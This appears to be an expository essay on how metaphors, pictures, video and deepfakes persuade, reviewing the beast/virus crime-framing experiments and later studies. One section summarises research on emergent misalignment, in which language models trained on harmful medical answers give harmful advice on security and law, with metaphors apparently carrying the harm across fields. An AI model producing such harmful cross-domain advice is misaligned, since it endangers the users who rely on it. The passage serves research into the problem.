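In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract subjects through more concrete ones. Someone who speaks of digesting information, for example, is thinking of ideas as food. Psychologists who study analogy describe the process in steps. A person who reads that crime is a virus first matches the parts of the two subjects, so that crime corresponds to the infection and the city's residents to the population at risk. She then draws a new conclusion about crime from what she knows about viruses, such as that prevention works better than treating one case at a time. Prevention now seems an obvious thing to try, even though the text never mentions it.

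This is metaphorical framing, which means describing one thing in terms of another so that some causes, judgements or remedies stand out. The front room metaphor suggests asking strangers to slow down, or perhaps shutting the door on them. The artery metaphor makes restricting the flow in any way sound dangerous.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked 28 people how to deal with a literal virus or a literal wild beast in a city, to find out which remedies people associate with each. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread, with measures such as vaccines, education and better hygiene, while everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it.

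Public policies sometimes fit the metaphors used for the problems they address. Ronald Reagan's "war on drugs" came with longer prison sentences, while an epidemiologist in Chicago has run a crime-prevention programme based on methods doctors use against AIDS and tuberculosis. But politicians who already want harsher sentences may choose the language of war for that reason, so these cases can't show that the metaphor shaped the policy. An experiment can show whether a metaphor affects people's reasoning because the researcher decides who reads which metaphor.

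Carrying a remedy over from one problem to another is also a kind of reasoning, so metaphorical framing need not bypass judgement. The reasoning is risky because it depends on an unstated premise that crime resembles a virus in the respects that matter. That premise is easier to notice and check when someone says outright "crime spreads from person to person, so we should treat it like a disease" than when they say "crime is a virus".

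### The beast and virus experiments

In the first of their five experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a paragraph about Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the paragraph was the same for everyone and was mostly statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years.

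The students wrote down what Addison should do to reduce crime. Two people who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into "enforce" (more police, harsher penalties, more prisons) and "reform" (finding root causes, improving education, creating jobs). An answer that leaned towards one approach counted fully for it, and an evenly balanced answer counted as half for each. The two coders agreed well, and they left out 30 answers with no suggestion. Of the students who read the beast version, 74 per cent favoured enforcement, compared with 56 per cent of those who read the virus version.

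The remaining experiments, which ran online with American adults, tested what produced this gap:

| Experiment | Where the metaphor appeared | Usable answers | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In several phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | In one word of the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | Only in a separate word task | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | In one word of the first sentence | 178 | 40% | 22% |
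| 5 | In one word of the last sentence | 172 | 31% | 36% |

In the second experiment, the two versions differed by one word, describing crime as either a "beast" or a "virus" "ravaging the city of Addison". Many people asked only for more police, which could mean more arrests or more officers visiting schools, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky had also asked what a police officer's role in Addison was. When they used those replies to sort the ambiguous answers, the gap widened to 59 per cent against 37.

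The third experiment tested whether the words "beast" and "virus" alone could have caused the effect by making people think of cages or vaccines. Participants gave a synonym for one of the words and then read a report that contained neither. The two groups' suggestions did not differ, so the word apparently has to describe crime to have an effect.

In the fourth and fifth experiments, people chose one of four subjects to investigate further: education, the economy, the police or the prisons. A metaphor affected this choice when it appeared in the first sentence, but not when it appeared in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky inferred that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what follows. If metaphors worked only by bringing a remedy to mind, the late one should have worked at least as well, because people read it just before they chose. The researchers had filled the report with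 phrases that suit either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened", which readers may interpret differently depending on whether they have a beast or a virus in mind.

Participants also marked the part of the report that had influenced them most. Only 3 per cent marked the metaphor in the first experiment, 7 per cent in the second and 15 per cent in the fourth. Most marked the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference in responses. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the metaphor's influence was "covert".

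That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The question was which part had influenced people most, and the statistics may well have influenced everyone more than the metaphor did. A reader could know that the word "beast" had influenced her and still mark the murder rate. The answers are better evidence that people underrate a metaphor's influence than that they fail to notice it. They also don't show whether people assessed the comparison, since someone may have considered whether crime spreads like a disease, decided that it does and then forgotten where the idea came from.

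### Four experiments that found no effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, raised three objections to the design. Other metaphors in the paragraph, including "in good shape" and "succumbed", reinforced the one-word metaphor being tested, so that word alone might not have been enough to influence reasoning. No control group had read a version without a metaphor, and nobody had asked participants for their views beforehand.

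To address each point in their own experiments, Steen and colleagues added a third version, "Crime is a problem", and wrote a plainer text in which, for example, the city had been "secure" instead of "in good shape". Each participant read one of the six combinations, then ranked five policies from a later study by Thibodeau and Boroditsky: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, better education, more welfare and jobs, and neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Following the earlier study, Steen and colleagues counted patrols, prison and neighbourhood watch as enforcement. Each participant's score was the number of enforcement policies among their top two choices.

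The first experiment used a Dutch text about the real city of Almere and had 253 participants. The second was set in Addison again and had 259 American participants. In both, participants also ranked the policies before reading the report. The third, with 252 participants, dropped this step in case it had affected the later answers. The fourth repeated the third with 1,026 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting a small effect.

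None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting phrases. In the largest, the average scores were 1.10 for "problem", 1.05 for "beast" and 1.09 for "virus". When only first choices are counted, as in the earlier research, 53 per cent of the beast group and 55 per cent of the virus group favoured enforcement, although the beast group was expected to favour it more. The 95 per cent interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 10 points lower in the beast group to 5 points higher. Gaps of 17 or 18 points, like those found in 2011, are far outside this interval.

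According to Steen and colleagues, reading about crime did change opinions, whichever version of the report people read. Average enforcement scores rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the first experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the second. But the researchers had asked about crime in the country's ten largest cities before the report, and about Almere or Addison afterwards. People may have recommended different policies for a city with a sudden rise in crime without changing their general views.

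### The dispute over neighbourhood watch

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the effect was present in the new data but hidden by an outdated coding scheme. In 2011, 35 people rated neighbourhood watch at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). In 2014, 242 people rated it at 37, while ratings of the other four policies barely changed. The 2014 group also matched neighbourhood watch with the virus metaphor more often than with the beast metaphor. These ratings suggested that neighbourhood watch now counted as reform, in which case the old coding would misclassify many choices as enforcement.

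One analysis combined a new experiment with the part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment that used the original text and a metaphor. Among these 876 people, the metaphor clearly affected which of the five policies they put first (p = .003), a result that does not depend on how the policies are coded. Most of the difference came from neighbourhood watch, which 32 per cent of the virus group chose, compared with 20 per cent of the beast group. The virus seemed to make people favour enforcement under the old coding, but under the new coding 34.0 per cent of the beast group chose enforcement against 29.6 per cent of the virus group, as the theory predicts.

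The recoding has independent support, but the result is still fragile. The difference between 34.0 and 29.6 per cent, again calculated from the published counts, is not statistically significant (p is about .16). Thibodeau and Boroditsky got a significant result (p = .041) from a model that an automatic procedure had selected from many candidates. That model allowed the metaphor to affect women and men differently, so the p-value applies to women, and the estimated effect for men was almost exactly zero. Contrary to the prediction, more people also chose welfare and jobs, one of the two clearest reform policies, after reading about a beast (24 per cent) than after reading about a virus (18 per cent).

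A second new experiment avoided the problem by offering only two options, street patrols and education. Of its 521 participants, 61.0 per cent chose patrols after "beast" and 53.4 per cent after "virus". This is probably the fairest test of the original claim, but it isn't decisive either. The reported p-value of .039 comes from testing whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. That test can mislead if the groups differ in size, because most people chose patrols after either metaphor. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a p-value of about .08 and an interval of roughly −1 to 16 points for the difference.

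The reply also lowered the estimated effect of the metaphors. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that their metaphors moved opinion by 18 to 22 points, more than the 8-point gap between Republicans and everyone else. By 2015, they put the effect at 5 to 7 points and the party gap at 10 to 20. They pointed out that one word in one paragraph is a weak treatment, and that politicians repeat and extend their metaphors.

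The new data also allowed a more direct test of the claim that metaphors influence people covertly. Of the 1,123 people whose answers Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled, about 65 per cent could fill in the missing word in "Crime is a ___" or supply a close synonym. Those who remembered the metaphor were no more likely to choose policies that matched it than those who had forgotten it. So most readers noticed the word, and whatever influence it had did not depend on remembering it. A memory test can't show whether they knew it had influenced them.

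Steen and colleagues had used "Crime is a problem" as a neutral control, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued in their reply that replacing a metaphor also changes a sentence's meaning, vividness and emotional arousal. They had 248 people rate four descriptions from 0 to 100 for how severe each made crime seem and how usual it was to say. "Problem" made crime seem less severe (58) than "beast" (80) or "virus" (78), and was far more usual (88, against 33 and 40). "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors for severity (81) but was still much more usual (73). If people who read "problem" and people who read "beast" gave the same answers, this would show only that the two descriptions have similar effects, not that "beast" has no effect.

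This is a good objection to calling any one sentence neutral, but it doesn't explain why people who read "beast" and people who read "virus" gave such similar answers in Steen and colleagues' experiments. It also creates a problem for those who raise it, because if a metaphor has no literal equivalent, as Black believed, researchers can compare metaphors with one another but can't isolate the effect of metaphor itself. Even comparing "beast" with "virus" may not hold the claims constant. A reader could take "beast" to mean that criminals are predators and "virus" to mean that crime has social causes, and a criminologist could dispute either claim.

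### Longer metaphors and pooled results

In *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)*, Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues (2015) tested whether a metaphor has more effect when it extends beyond one word, and found only "limited support" for this hypothesis. They ran two experiments, one for each metaphor, with 354 and 361 participants. Five groups read texts with progressively more sentences continuing the metaphor, then rated how well various policies would work. In the first experiment, ratings tended to rise for policies that did not fit the metaphor. In the second, they tended to rise for policies that did, once the researchers had taken political affiliation into account.

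Crime in Addison is only one topic, and metaphors might work better on others. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, pooled experiments that compared metaphorical with literal messages, and found a correlation of .07 between metaphor and attitude change, equivalent to a d of about 0.14. Metaphors also made a speaker seem slightly more dynamic (r = .06) but no more competent or trustworthy. Of the six explanations they considered, the results best supported the one that metaphors help people organize a message's arguments. If so, a metaphor would persuade partly by making the arguments easier to evaluate.

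The correlation rose to .42, or a d of about 0.9, for a single, novel metaphor about a familiar subject near the start of a message. This result deserves caution because Sopory and Dillard examined seven features, and a search for the best combination will tend to pick out results that chance has inflated. The plainer text of Steen and colleagues nearly meets these conditions. Its first sentence contained its only metaphor, either "beast" or "virus", for a subject that everyone knows, and people rated both metaphors as unusual. In the largest experiment, its readers gave average scores of 1.11 for "beast", 1.08 for "virus" and 1.14 for "problem".

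A more recent meta-analysis covered only political messages, in 91 studies from 2000 to 2017 with 34,783 participants. Metaphorical framing had an average advantage of d = 0.11 over non-metaphorical framing, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.14. The researchers counted two very different things as metaphorical. In 55 studies, the metaphor was in the wording, such as describing the euro crisis with "under fire" and "casualties". In the other 36, it was in the general approach to the subject. For example, a news report that covers an election as a contest of strategies treats politics as war even if it contains no military words.

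The average effect (d) was 0.22 for metaphorical approaches and 0.04 for metaphorical wording. The larger figure is weak evidence about the effect of form, because a report on campaign strategy and a report on the candidates' policies contain different information. The figure for wording is a better measure of that effect, and it is tiny. With a d of 0.04, about 52 per cent of people who read the metaphor would score above the average of those who read the literal version. Metaphorical wording had a larger effect on beliefs (0.27, from 16 studies) than on attitudes (0.03, from 44), so it may change how people understand an issue more than which side they take. But the interval for beliefs is wide, from 0.06 to 0.48.

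Publication bias may have raised even these averages. Smaller studies reported larger effects. Studies in journals averaged 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, though that difference could be due to chance.

Averages also hide cases in which a metaphor backfires. In 2021 Amber Boeynaems, Christian Burgers and Elly Konijn reported that figurative language made right-wing rhetoric against immigration less persuasive. Readers may find such language extreme, or recognize it as an attempt to persuade them, and then resist the message. A metaphor can also suggest a response that doesn't serve the persuader's purpose. The psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found that describing cancer as an enemy weakened people's intentions to cut down on things that raise their risk of it, plausibly because people don't associate fighting an enemy with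 restraint.

### Metaphors and language models

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of metaphors, so metaphors could affect models as well as human readers. In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) studied the role of metaphors in emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful material in one field, such as bad medical advice, tends to behave harmfully in others. The researchers suspected that metaphors help the harm spread by linking one field with another. "Bypass", for instance, can apply to a physical obstacle, a medical precaution or a security check.

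In one experiment, researchers used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to find 49,772 metaphors in thousands of harmful medical answers. They then trained two copies of the model on those answers, hiding the metaphors from one copy and the same number of randomly chosen pieces of text from the other. When asked about computer security, the copy trained without the metaphors gave seriously harmful answers to 29 per cent of the questions, compared with 47 per cent for the other copy. On legal questions, the figures were 19 and 28 per cent. The differences were only two to five percentage points for a smaller model from DeepSeek.

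Random deletion is a sensible but imperfect control, because many randomly chosen pieces of text will be words like "the", whereas metaphors tend to be verbs and nouns that carry a sentence's meaning. The first copy may therefore have learned less of any kind of harmful advice.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models on 42,700 poems before training them on the harmful material. Qwen3-32B then gave seriously harmful answers to 60 per cent of legal questions, compared with 24 per cent without the poems. Metaphors explain only part of such increases, since poems with the metaphors hidden still produced about half the rise that complete poems did in the DeepSeek model. A different version of Qwen3-32B graded all the answers, though people who checked a sample usually agreed with its grades to within one point on a five-point scale.

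The metaphors in these experiments influenced models, not people. Repeatedly training a network to change its parameters has little in common with a resident reading one leaflet. The researchers illustrate their idea with an Addison example in which "beast" leads a model to recommend harsher policies than "virus" does. A chatbot might similarly pick up a metaphor from a user's question and give advice that fits it, but the study did not test how such advice affects anyone.

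No published experiment appears to have tested whether metaphors written by a language model persuade readers. Research on AI persuasion has mostly looked at other features. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compared seven studies on features such as the model, the topic, the length of the message and whether people could reply. A suitable experiment would be easy to set up, since a model can quickly write versions of the Mill Road leaflet that compare the road to a front room, compare it to an artery or use no metaphor. But to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.04, the average for metaphorical wording in politics, researchers would need nearly 20,000 readers, split evenly between two groups.

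## How pictures, video and vivid description persuade

Suppose the campaign group turns its fourth leaflet into a photograph of a child's red glove on the Mill Road crossing, with headlights behind it. Some residents may think it records something that happened there. Others will assume someone staged it but still feel uneasy about the road. An image generator can make such a picture in seconds, and a chatbot can describe one so that readers imagine it. Experiments suggest that video often makes people more willing to believe that an event happened, but that it changes their opinions much less, and in some comparisons no more than text does.

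### Evidence and evocation

A picture can persuade because it looks like evidence. A photograph of a crash on Mill Road gives a resident reason to believe the crash happened, because cameras normally record what is in front of them. If an AI system made the photograph, it is not evidence of a crash, but a viewer who doesn't know this will still treat it as evidence. *Seeing is Deceiving?* used a generative model to enlarge or shrink the crowds in social media pictures of protests, and participants' estimates of crowd size rose or fell to match.

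A picture can also evoke a feeling or a comparison without anyone mistaking it for a record. Readers don't treat a cartoon of a councillor on strings as evidence that developers control her. The same is true of many deepfakes, which are videos, images or recordings in which AI makes people appear to do or say things they never did. Only a fraction of political deepfakes are deceptive, according to *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025). Others are satire or advocacy.

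Finding out that the picture of the glove came from an image generator removes any evidence that a child dropped it there, but the picture may be just as sad. During the 2026 US midterm campaign, Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that AI-generated advertisements were spreading and that experts feared voters would start to doubt real footage too. Such doubt would make pictures weaker as evidence, but it needn't make them less moving, since people cry at films they know are fiction.

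### Can a picture argue?

In *Can Pictures Be Arguments?* (1996), David Fleming denied that a picture can be an argument by itself. If it could, viewers could evaluate some visual persuasion as they would any other argument. Fleming held that an argument has two parts, a claim that people could dispute and some support for it. A writer can show which part is which with a word like "because", but a picture presents everything at once. A picture is also hard to refute, since it has no equivalent of the word "not". Fleming did accept that a picture can support a claim that someone makes in words. On his view, the glove becomes part of an argument only when the leaflet includes the caption "Cut the limit to 20".

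David Birdsell and Leo Groarke took the opposite view the same year in *Toward a Theory of Visual Argument*. They pointed out that words can be vague too, and that people interpret both words and pictures from context. One example was an American anti-smoking poster of a fish on a hook, with the words "don't you get hooked!" Viewers easily work out that they should be wary of cigarettes because cigarettes can trap and harm them. Fleming could reply that the caption supplies the claim.

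J. Anthony Blair defended visual arguments but thought they were rare. He held that a picture counts as an argument only if viewers can work out from it both a claim and a reason for the claim, and that most television advertising fails this test. He later discussed an advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign that arguably passes it. A small girl counts petals as she pulls them off a daisy, then a man's voice counts down and a nuclear explosion fills the screen. Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, is never mentioned, but viewers who knew of his remarks about nuclear weapons could infer that he might start a nuclear war and that they should therefore vote for Johnson.

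Part of this dispute is about how to define "argument", which experiments can't settle. But they can test whether viewers take the same argument from a picture, and for many pictures viewers probably don't. The red glove could support a lower speed limit, a footbridge, a crossing patrol or a warning to parents. An opponent can't easily rebut the argument when each resident fills it in differently.

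Even a paraphrase that people agree on leaves something out. In 1964 everyone already accepted the sentence "A nuclear war would kill children", but it moved few people the way the advertisement did. The rhetoric scholar Jens Kjeldsen has argued that pictures can make the importance and strength of an argument salient. If so, a picture might help people evaluate an argument by making them grasp how bad a harm would be. But a picture of a harm doesn't show how likely it is. The glove would look the same on a road with only one injury in fifty years.

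### Visual metaphor in advertising

Advertisers often use pictures to compare a product with something else. Barbara Phillips and Edward McQuarrie distinguished three ways of arranging the comparison. To illustrate the metaphor of Mill Road as a front room, a designer could place a photograph of the road beside one of a front room (juxtaposition), stand a sofa and a lamp on the tarmac (fusion), or show only a front room with tyre marks across the carpet, so that viewers have to infer the road (replacement).

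In *Visual Rhetoric in Advertising* (1999), McQuarrie and David Mick compared real advertisements with copies they had altered to remove the visual figure. In one advertisement, a packet of travel-sickness tablets formed the buckle of a car's seat belt, which suggests that the tablets protect passengers as a belt does. People thought more about the versions with figures and liked them more. This advantage shrank or disappeared among people who lacked the cultural knowledge to understand the figures.

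The picture may persuade through an implied argument, because a viewer who works out the comparison has given herself a reason to buy the tablets. Or she may enjoy solving a small puzzle and feel warmer towards the brand, whatever the comparison implies. In a later experiment, McQuarrie and Phillips found that metaphorical advertisements led people to draw several favourable conclusions about a brand, and that people did so more spontaneously when the metaphor was in a picture. This supports the first explanation. Se-Hoon Jeong tested both explanations in a 2008 experiment, and his results suggested that both contribute.

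Removing a visual metaphor, like removing a verbal one, usually removes the claim it implies. A cleaner test would be to tell all participants that the tablets protect passengers, then compare those who also saw the seat-belt buckle with those who saw an ordinary packet. Liking an advertisement is also a weak measure of persuasion, because someone can admire the seat-belt image and remain unconvinced that the tablets work.

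### Vivid wording

A chatbot that produces only text can still create images in a reader's mind. In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross described information as vivid if it is emotionally interesting, concrete enough to provoke mental images, and close to the audience in time, place or the senses. They expected people to give vivid information too much weight. Researchers call this extra influence the vividness effect.

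An experiment from the same year, by Robert Reyes, William Thompson and Gordon Bower, shows how the effect might work. People read evidence from a drunk-driving trial. In the plain version, the defendant knocked a bowl off a table as he left a party. In the vivid version, the bowl was full of guacamole, which splattered over a white carpet, though this has no bearing on how drunk he was. The vivid detail made no clear difference to people's judgements at the time, but two days later they leaned towards whichever side had presented the vivid evidence, perhaps because they remembered more of it.

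Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on vividness in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) and concluded that there was little evidence that it makes messages more persuasive. Colourful language usually persuaded no better than dull language, and adding pictures usually made no difference. Individual cases often persuaded better than statistics, but that may only mean that people make poor use of statistics. Taylor and Thompson suggested that vividness might matter more when messages compete for attention, as they do outside the laboratory.

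The effect may seem obvious because people expect vividness to persuade others. In 1988 Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues found that people had this expectation even though vivid messages persuaded them no more than pallid ones. Vivid details can also distract. In a 1993 experiment by Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly, people who were paying little attention found a vivid message less persuasive than a plain one. Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues later found that vividness helped when it was confined to the main point and the arguments were strong. A 2016 meta-analysis by Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola found a positive average effect, so the effect may be elusive rather than non-existent.

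These results bear on whether to describe a scene or show it. The article that introduces the *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, a collection of videos for psychologists, points out that readers must imagine a scene for themselves, whereas a video supplies it. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a systematic review, suggests that this effort might explain why some earlier research found smaller effects for video than for text. A resident who reads about the glove may picture her own daughter's. A photograph shows her the actual colour, size and street, which makes it better evidence but leaves her less to imagine.

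### The same message as video and text

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) is the most informative comparison of video with text. The researchers collected 72 clips, of which 48 were professional political advertisements and 24 were popular YouTube clips about covid-19. They transcribed each clip in full and added descriptions of the important visuals. The 7,609 American participants each responded to several messages. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned them to watch the video, read the transcript or receive nothing.

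Participants who received a message rated whether the events in it had really happened, such as whether Senator Bernie Sanders "actually said" that public colleges should be free. All participants, including the control group, rated how much they agreed with the message's main claim, in this case that public colleges should be free.

| Outcome | Comparison | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
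|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | Video against transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the claim | Video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the claim | Transcript against no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Watching Sanders speak, rather than reading the transcript, made people more certain that he had spoken but only slightly more inclined to agree with him. The advantage was 0.08 standard deviations, so about 53 per cent of people who watched the video would score above the average of those who read the transcript. Video had almost no effect on whether people wanted to learn more about a topic.

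Video's advantage on agreement is small, but so was the effect of the transcripts. Watching a clip moved people about twice as far as reading its transcript, so roughly half of the video's effect came from something other than the information in the transcript. This is close to an effect of form rather than information, although a written description of a face can't include everything a viewer sees in it. Nor is it purely visual, because the videos also had voices, music and editing. Campaigns are unlikely to use annotated transcripts, and Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a well-written article might persuade better than a transcript, which would narrow the gap.

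An experiment on foreign policy supports that suggestion. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) presented a scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text alone or a short text. The hypothesis was that the video would produce the strongest emotions and the largest shifts in policy preferences. Its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. The short text did worse than all three on everything except attentiveness. The amount of detail seems to have mattered more than the medium here, although the experiment may have missed a small difference between the video and the long text.

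Video adds credibility less reliably when the story is false. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger) found that deepfakes of politicians were about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) tested two false news articles on 982 Americans in December 2023. One blamed a missile strike for the disappearance of flight MH370, and the other reported a peace deal between Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Different groups saw each story as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with a real video taken out of context.

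For the MH370 story, the format made no difference to credibility, emotion or willingness to engage with the article. For the peace deal, the real video was more credible and engaging than the text, while AI images rarely did better than text. Plausible footage of the two leaders was easy to find because they had appeared on camera many times, whereas nobody has footage of a missile hitting MH370. A picture may make a false story more believable mainly when viewers would expect such a picture to exist. The results for AI images date from 2023 and may understate what current generators can do.

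A realistic appearance can arouse suspicion. Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Is a Picture Worth 280 Characters?*, showed Americans the same words either as plain text or as a realistic graphic of a presidential tweet, a leaked intelligence report or a newspaper article. The graphics made little difference overall, but people who saw the mock intelligence report were more likely to doubt that it was genuine, and this result held when the researchers repeated the experiment. Federal regulations had led the researchers to leave off the "Top Secret" markings, and some participants may have noticed. The graphics depicted documents, not events, so the experiments show little about the emotional power of pictures.

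Most of these studies measured opinions straight after a message. One Dutch trial, *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention*, measured people's diet and weight after an obesity programme. Compared with a control group, people who used the video version had a lower body mass index and energy intake, while those who used the text version had a lower energy intake only. Video may well have worked better than text, but as with the audio and printed health stories, this pattern alone isn't enough to establish that.

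### Adding pictures to words

Campaigners can usually combine a picture with an argument, as in a leaflet. In *Assessing the Persuasive Effect of AI-Generated Image Support of Arguments*, Quadras, Stede and Wachsmuth (2026) used generative AI to write logical and emotional arguments for and against positions on five controversial topics, and to create images to go with them. In one study, participants picked the image that best matched each argument. In another, participants judged the effect of arguments with and without their images. The images appeared to make some arguments more effective, but the results varied across topics.

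Participants in this research rated how effective the arguments seemed, which is a weaker measure than a change in their own views. Collins and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how much vivid material persuades them, so these ratings may overstate its effect. The same caution applies to datasets of people's ratings, such as *PVP* (2025), which developers can use to train systems that make or score persuasive images.

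Ciccarone (2025), in *An Image is Worth 40.38 Words*, varied pictures and words independently. He took news footage of one immigration event from Fox News, which leans Republican, and MSNBC, which leans Democratic. He removed the channels' logos, had a generated voice read the scripts, and combined the images and words from each side in every possible way. Participants watched a clip that lasted about thirty seconds or about two minutes.

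Republican images made the broadcast seem 0.2 standard deviations more Republican in both the short and long clips. They also increased fear, anger and disgust and reduced sympathy. In the short clips, they made people less likely to donate to a charity for immigrants. But they didn't change views on immigration policy at either length. Republican words made those views more hostile to immigration, though only in the long clips.

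Ciccarone concludes that images work quickly through emotion, while words need time and work through substance. His experiment fits that account but supports some parts of it better than others. The effect on donations was concentrated among Republicans who saw short clips, and the effect of words on policy views among Democrats who saw long ones. Chance results tend to be more common in narrow subgroups like these. The two channels also filmed different things. Pictures of a crowd at a fence and of a tired family carry different information about the same event, so a viewer who reacts differently to them may be responding to evidence. The paper's title comes from a separate analysis, in which a computer model predicted a video's partisan slant as well from its opening image as from about 40 words. That figure measures how well software can classify a video, not how much the video persuades.

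The trial of AI-written letters from the future showed a similar gap between feeling and opinion. The letters made parents feel more empathy but did not increase their support for climate policies. Such a gap is a reason not to judge a picture's persuasive power by the emotions it arouses.

Visual style can also do harm. *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?* (Sui, 2026) used AI-generated video to vary how informal a political candidate's surroundings and script were, while keeping the face, voice and political message the same. Informality made candidates seem less competent and no closer to voters. Sui also examined 16,572 real Instagram videos, where informal visuals were associated with higher engagement. A campaign that judged its videos by likes might therefore choose a style that makes its candidate seem less competent.

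### Deepfakes that viewers doubt

A deepfake video can make viewers think worse of the person in it even when they realize it is fake. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports this finding from Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. These viewers have apparently evaluated the video and rejected it as evidence, so it has influenced them in some other way.

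The 2021 experiment involved more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a genuine political speech and others a deepfake. In the American deepfake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi sympathized with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme speech against immigrants. The researchers questioned participants at the start, two days later and three days after that.

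Viewers found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches. Even so, the videos lowered opinions of both politicians, most of all among their own supporters, though they did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot. By the last survey, opinions had mostly recovered. These viewers were sceptical from the beginning, although Petrova writes that video evidence "often bypasses normal skepticism".

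Averages like these don't show that the video influenced people who didn't believe it. Suppose eighty viewers out of a hundred dismiss the video and keep their opinion of Pelosi, while the other twenty believe it and think much less of her. Average belief is low and her average rating falls, even though nobody who recognized the fake changed their opinion of her. To rule this out, researchers need to look at the ratings from people who rejected the video, or change how many viewers believe it and see whether the drop in her rating changes too.

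The fact-checks in the experiment come closer to such a test, because the researchers randomly chose who read one. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. If belief had caused the damage, the fact-checks should have undone some of it. However, most viewers already doubted the videos, so the fact-checks could lower belief only a little, and any repair may have been too small to detect.

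Partial belief could also explain much of the damage. A voter who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Pelosi defended the rioters has some reason to trust her less. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an earlier experiment with 1,187 people, found that an implausible deepfake of a leading Democrat was less credible than a plausible one but did more damage. Partial belief would explain this because implausible statements tend to be more extreme, and a small chance that a politician said something appalling may matter more than a good chance that she said something slightly embarrassing.

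Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, studied people who said that a video was fake. They filmed an actor as a fictional council official, "John Carter", apparently admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe, then used software to swap the actor's face. In their first experiment, 75 people were warned that the video was a deepfake before they watched it. A control group of 100 watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

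Of the 75 people who received the warning, 52 agreed that the video was a deepfake. They still gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, a difference of almost one standard deviation. More than half of them cited what Carter said in the video as a reason for thinking him guilty. A second experiment found a smaller difference among 47 such people (0.43 against −0.29). The researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together, so some of these people may only have suspected a fake.

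The second experiment also randomly varied the warning. Some people read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read that this particular video was one. Among those who watched the deepfake, the average ratings were:

| Group | Carter is guilty | The video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| No warning (37 people) | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| General reminder (40) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Specific warning (34) | 0.62 | 1.88 |
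| Control video (48) | −0.29 | 0.00 |

The general reminder and the specific warning both sharply reduced ratings of guilt, to almost the same level. The specific warning also made people much surer that the video was fake, but the reminder did not make them any surer. So what people said about the video's authenticity was a poor measure of how much they relied on it. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two warnings.

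The fictional setting allows another explanation. John Carter exists only in the experiment, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. They may have treated him as a character and judged what happened in the story, just as film audiences can consider a character guilty of murder while knowing that an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule out explanations of this kind.

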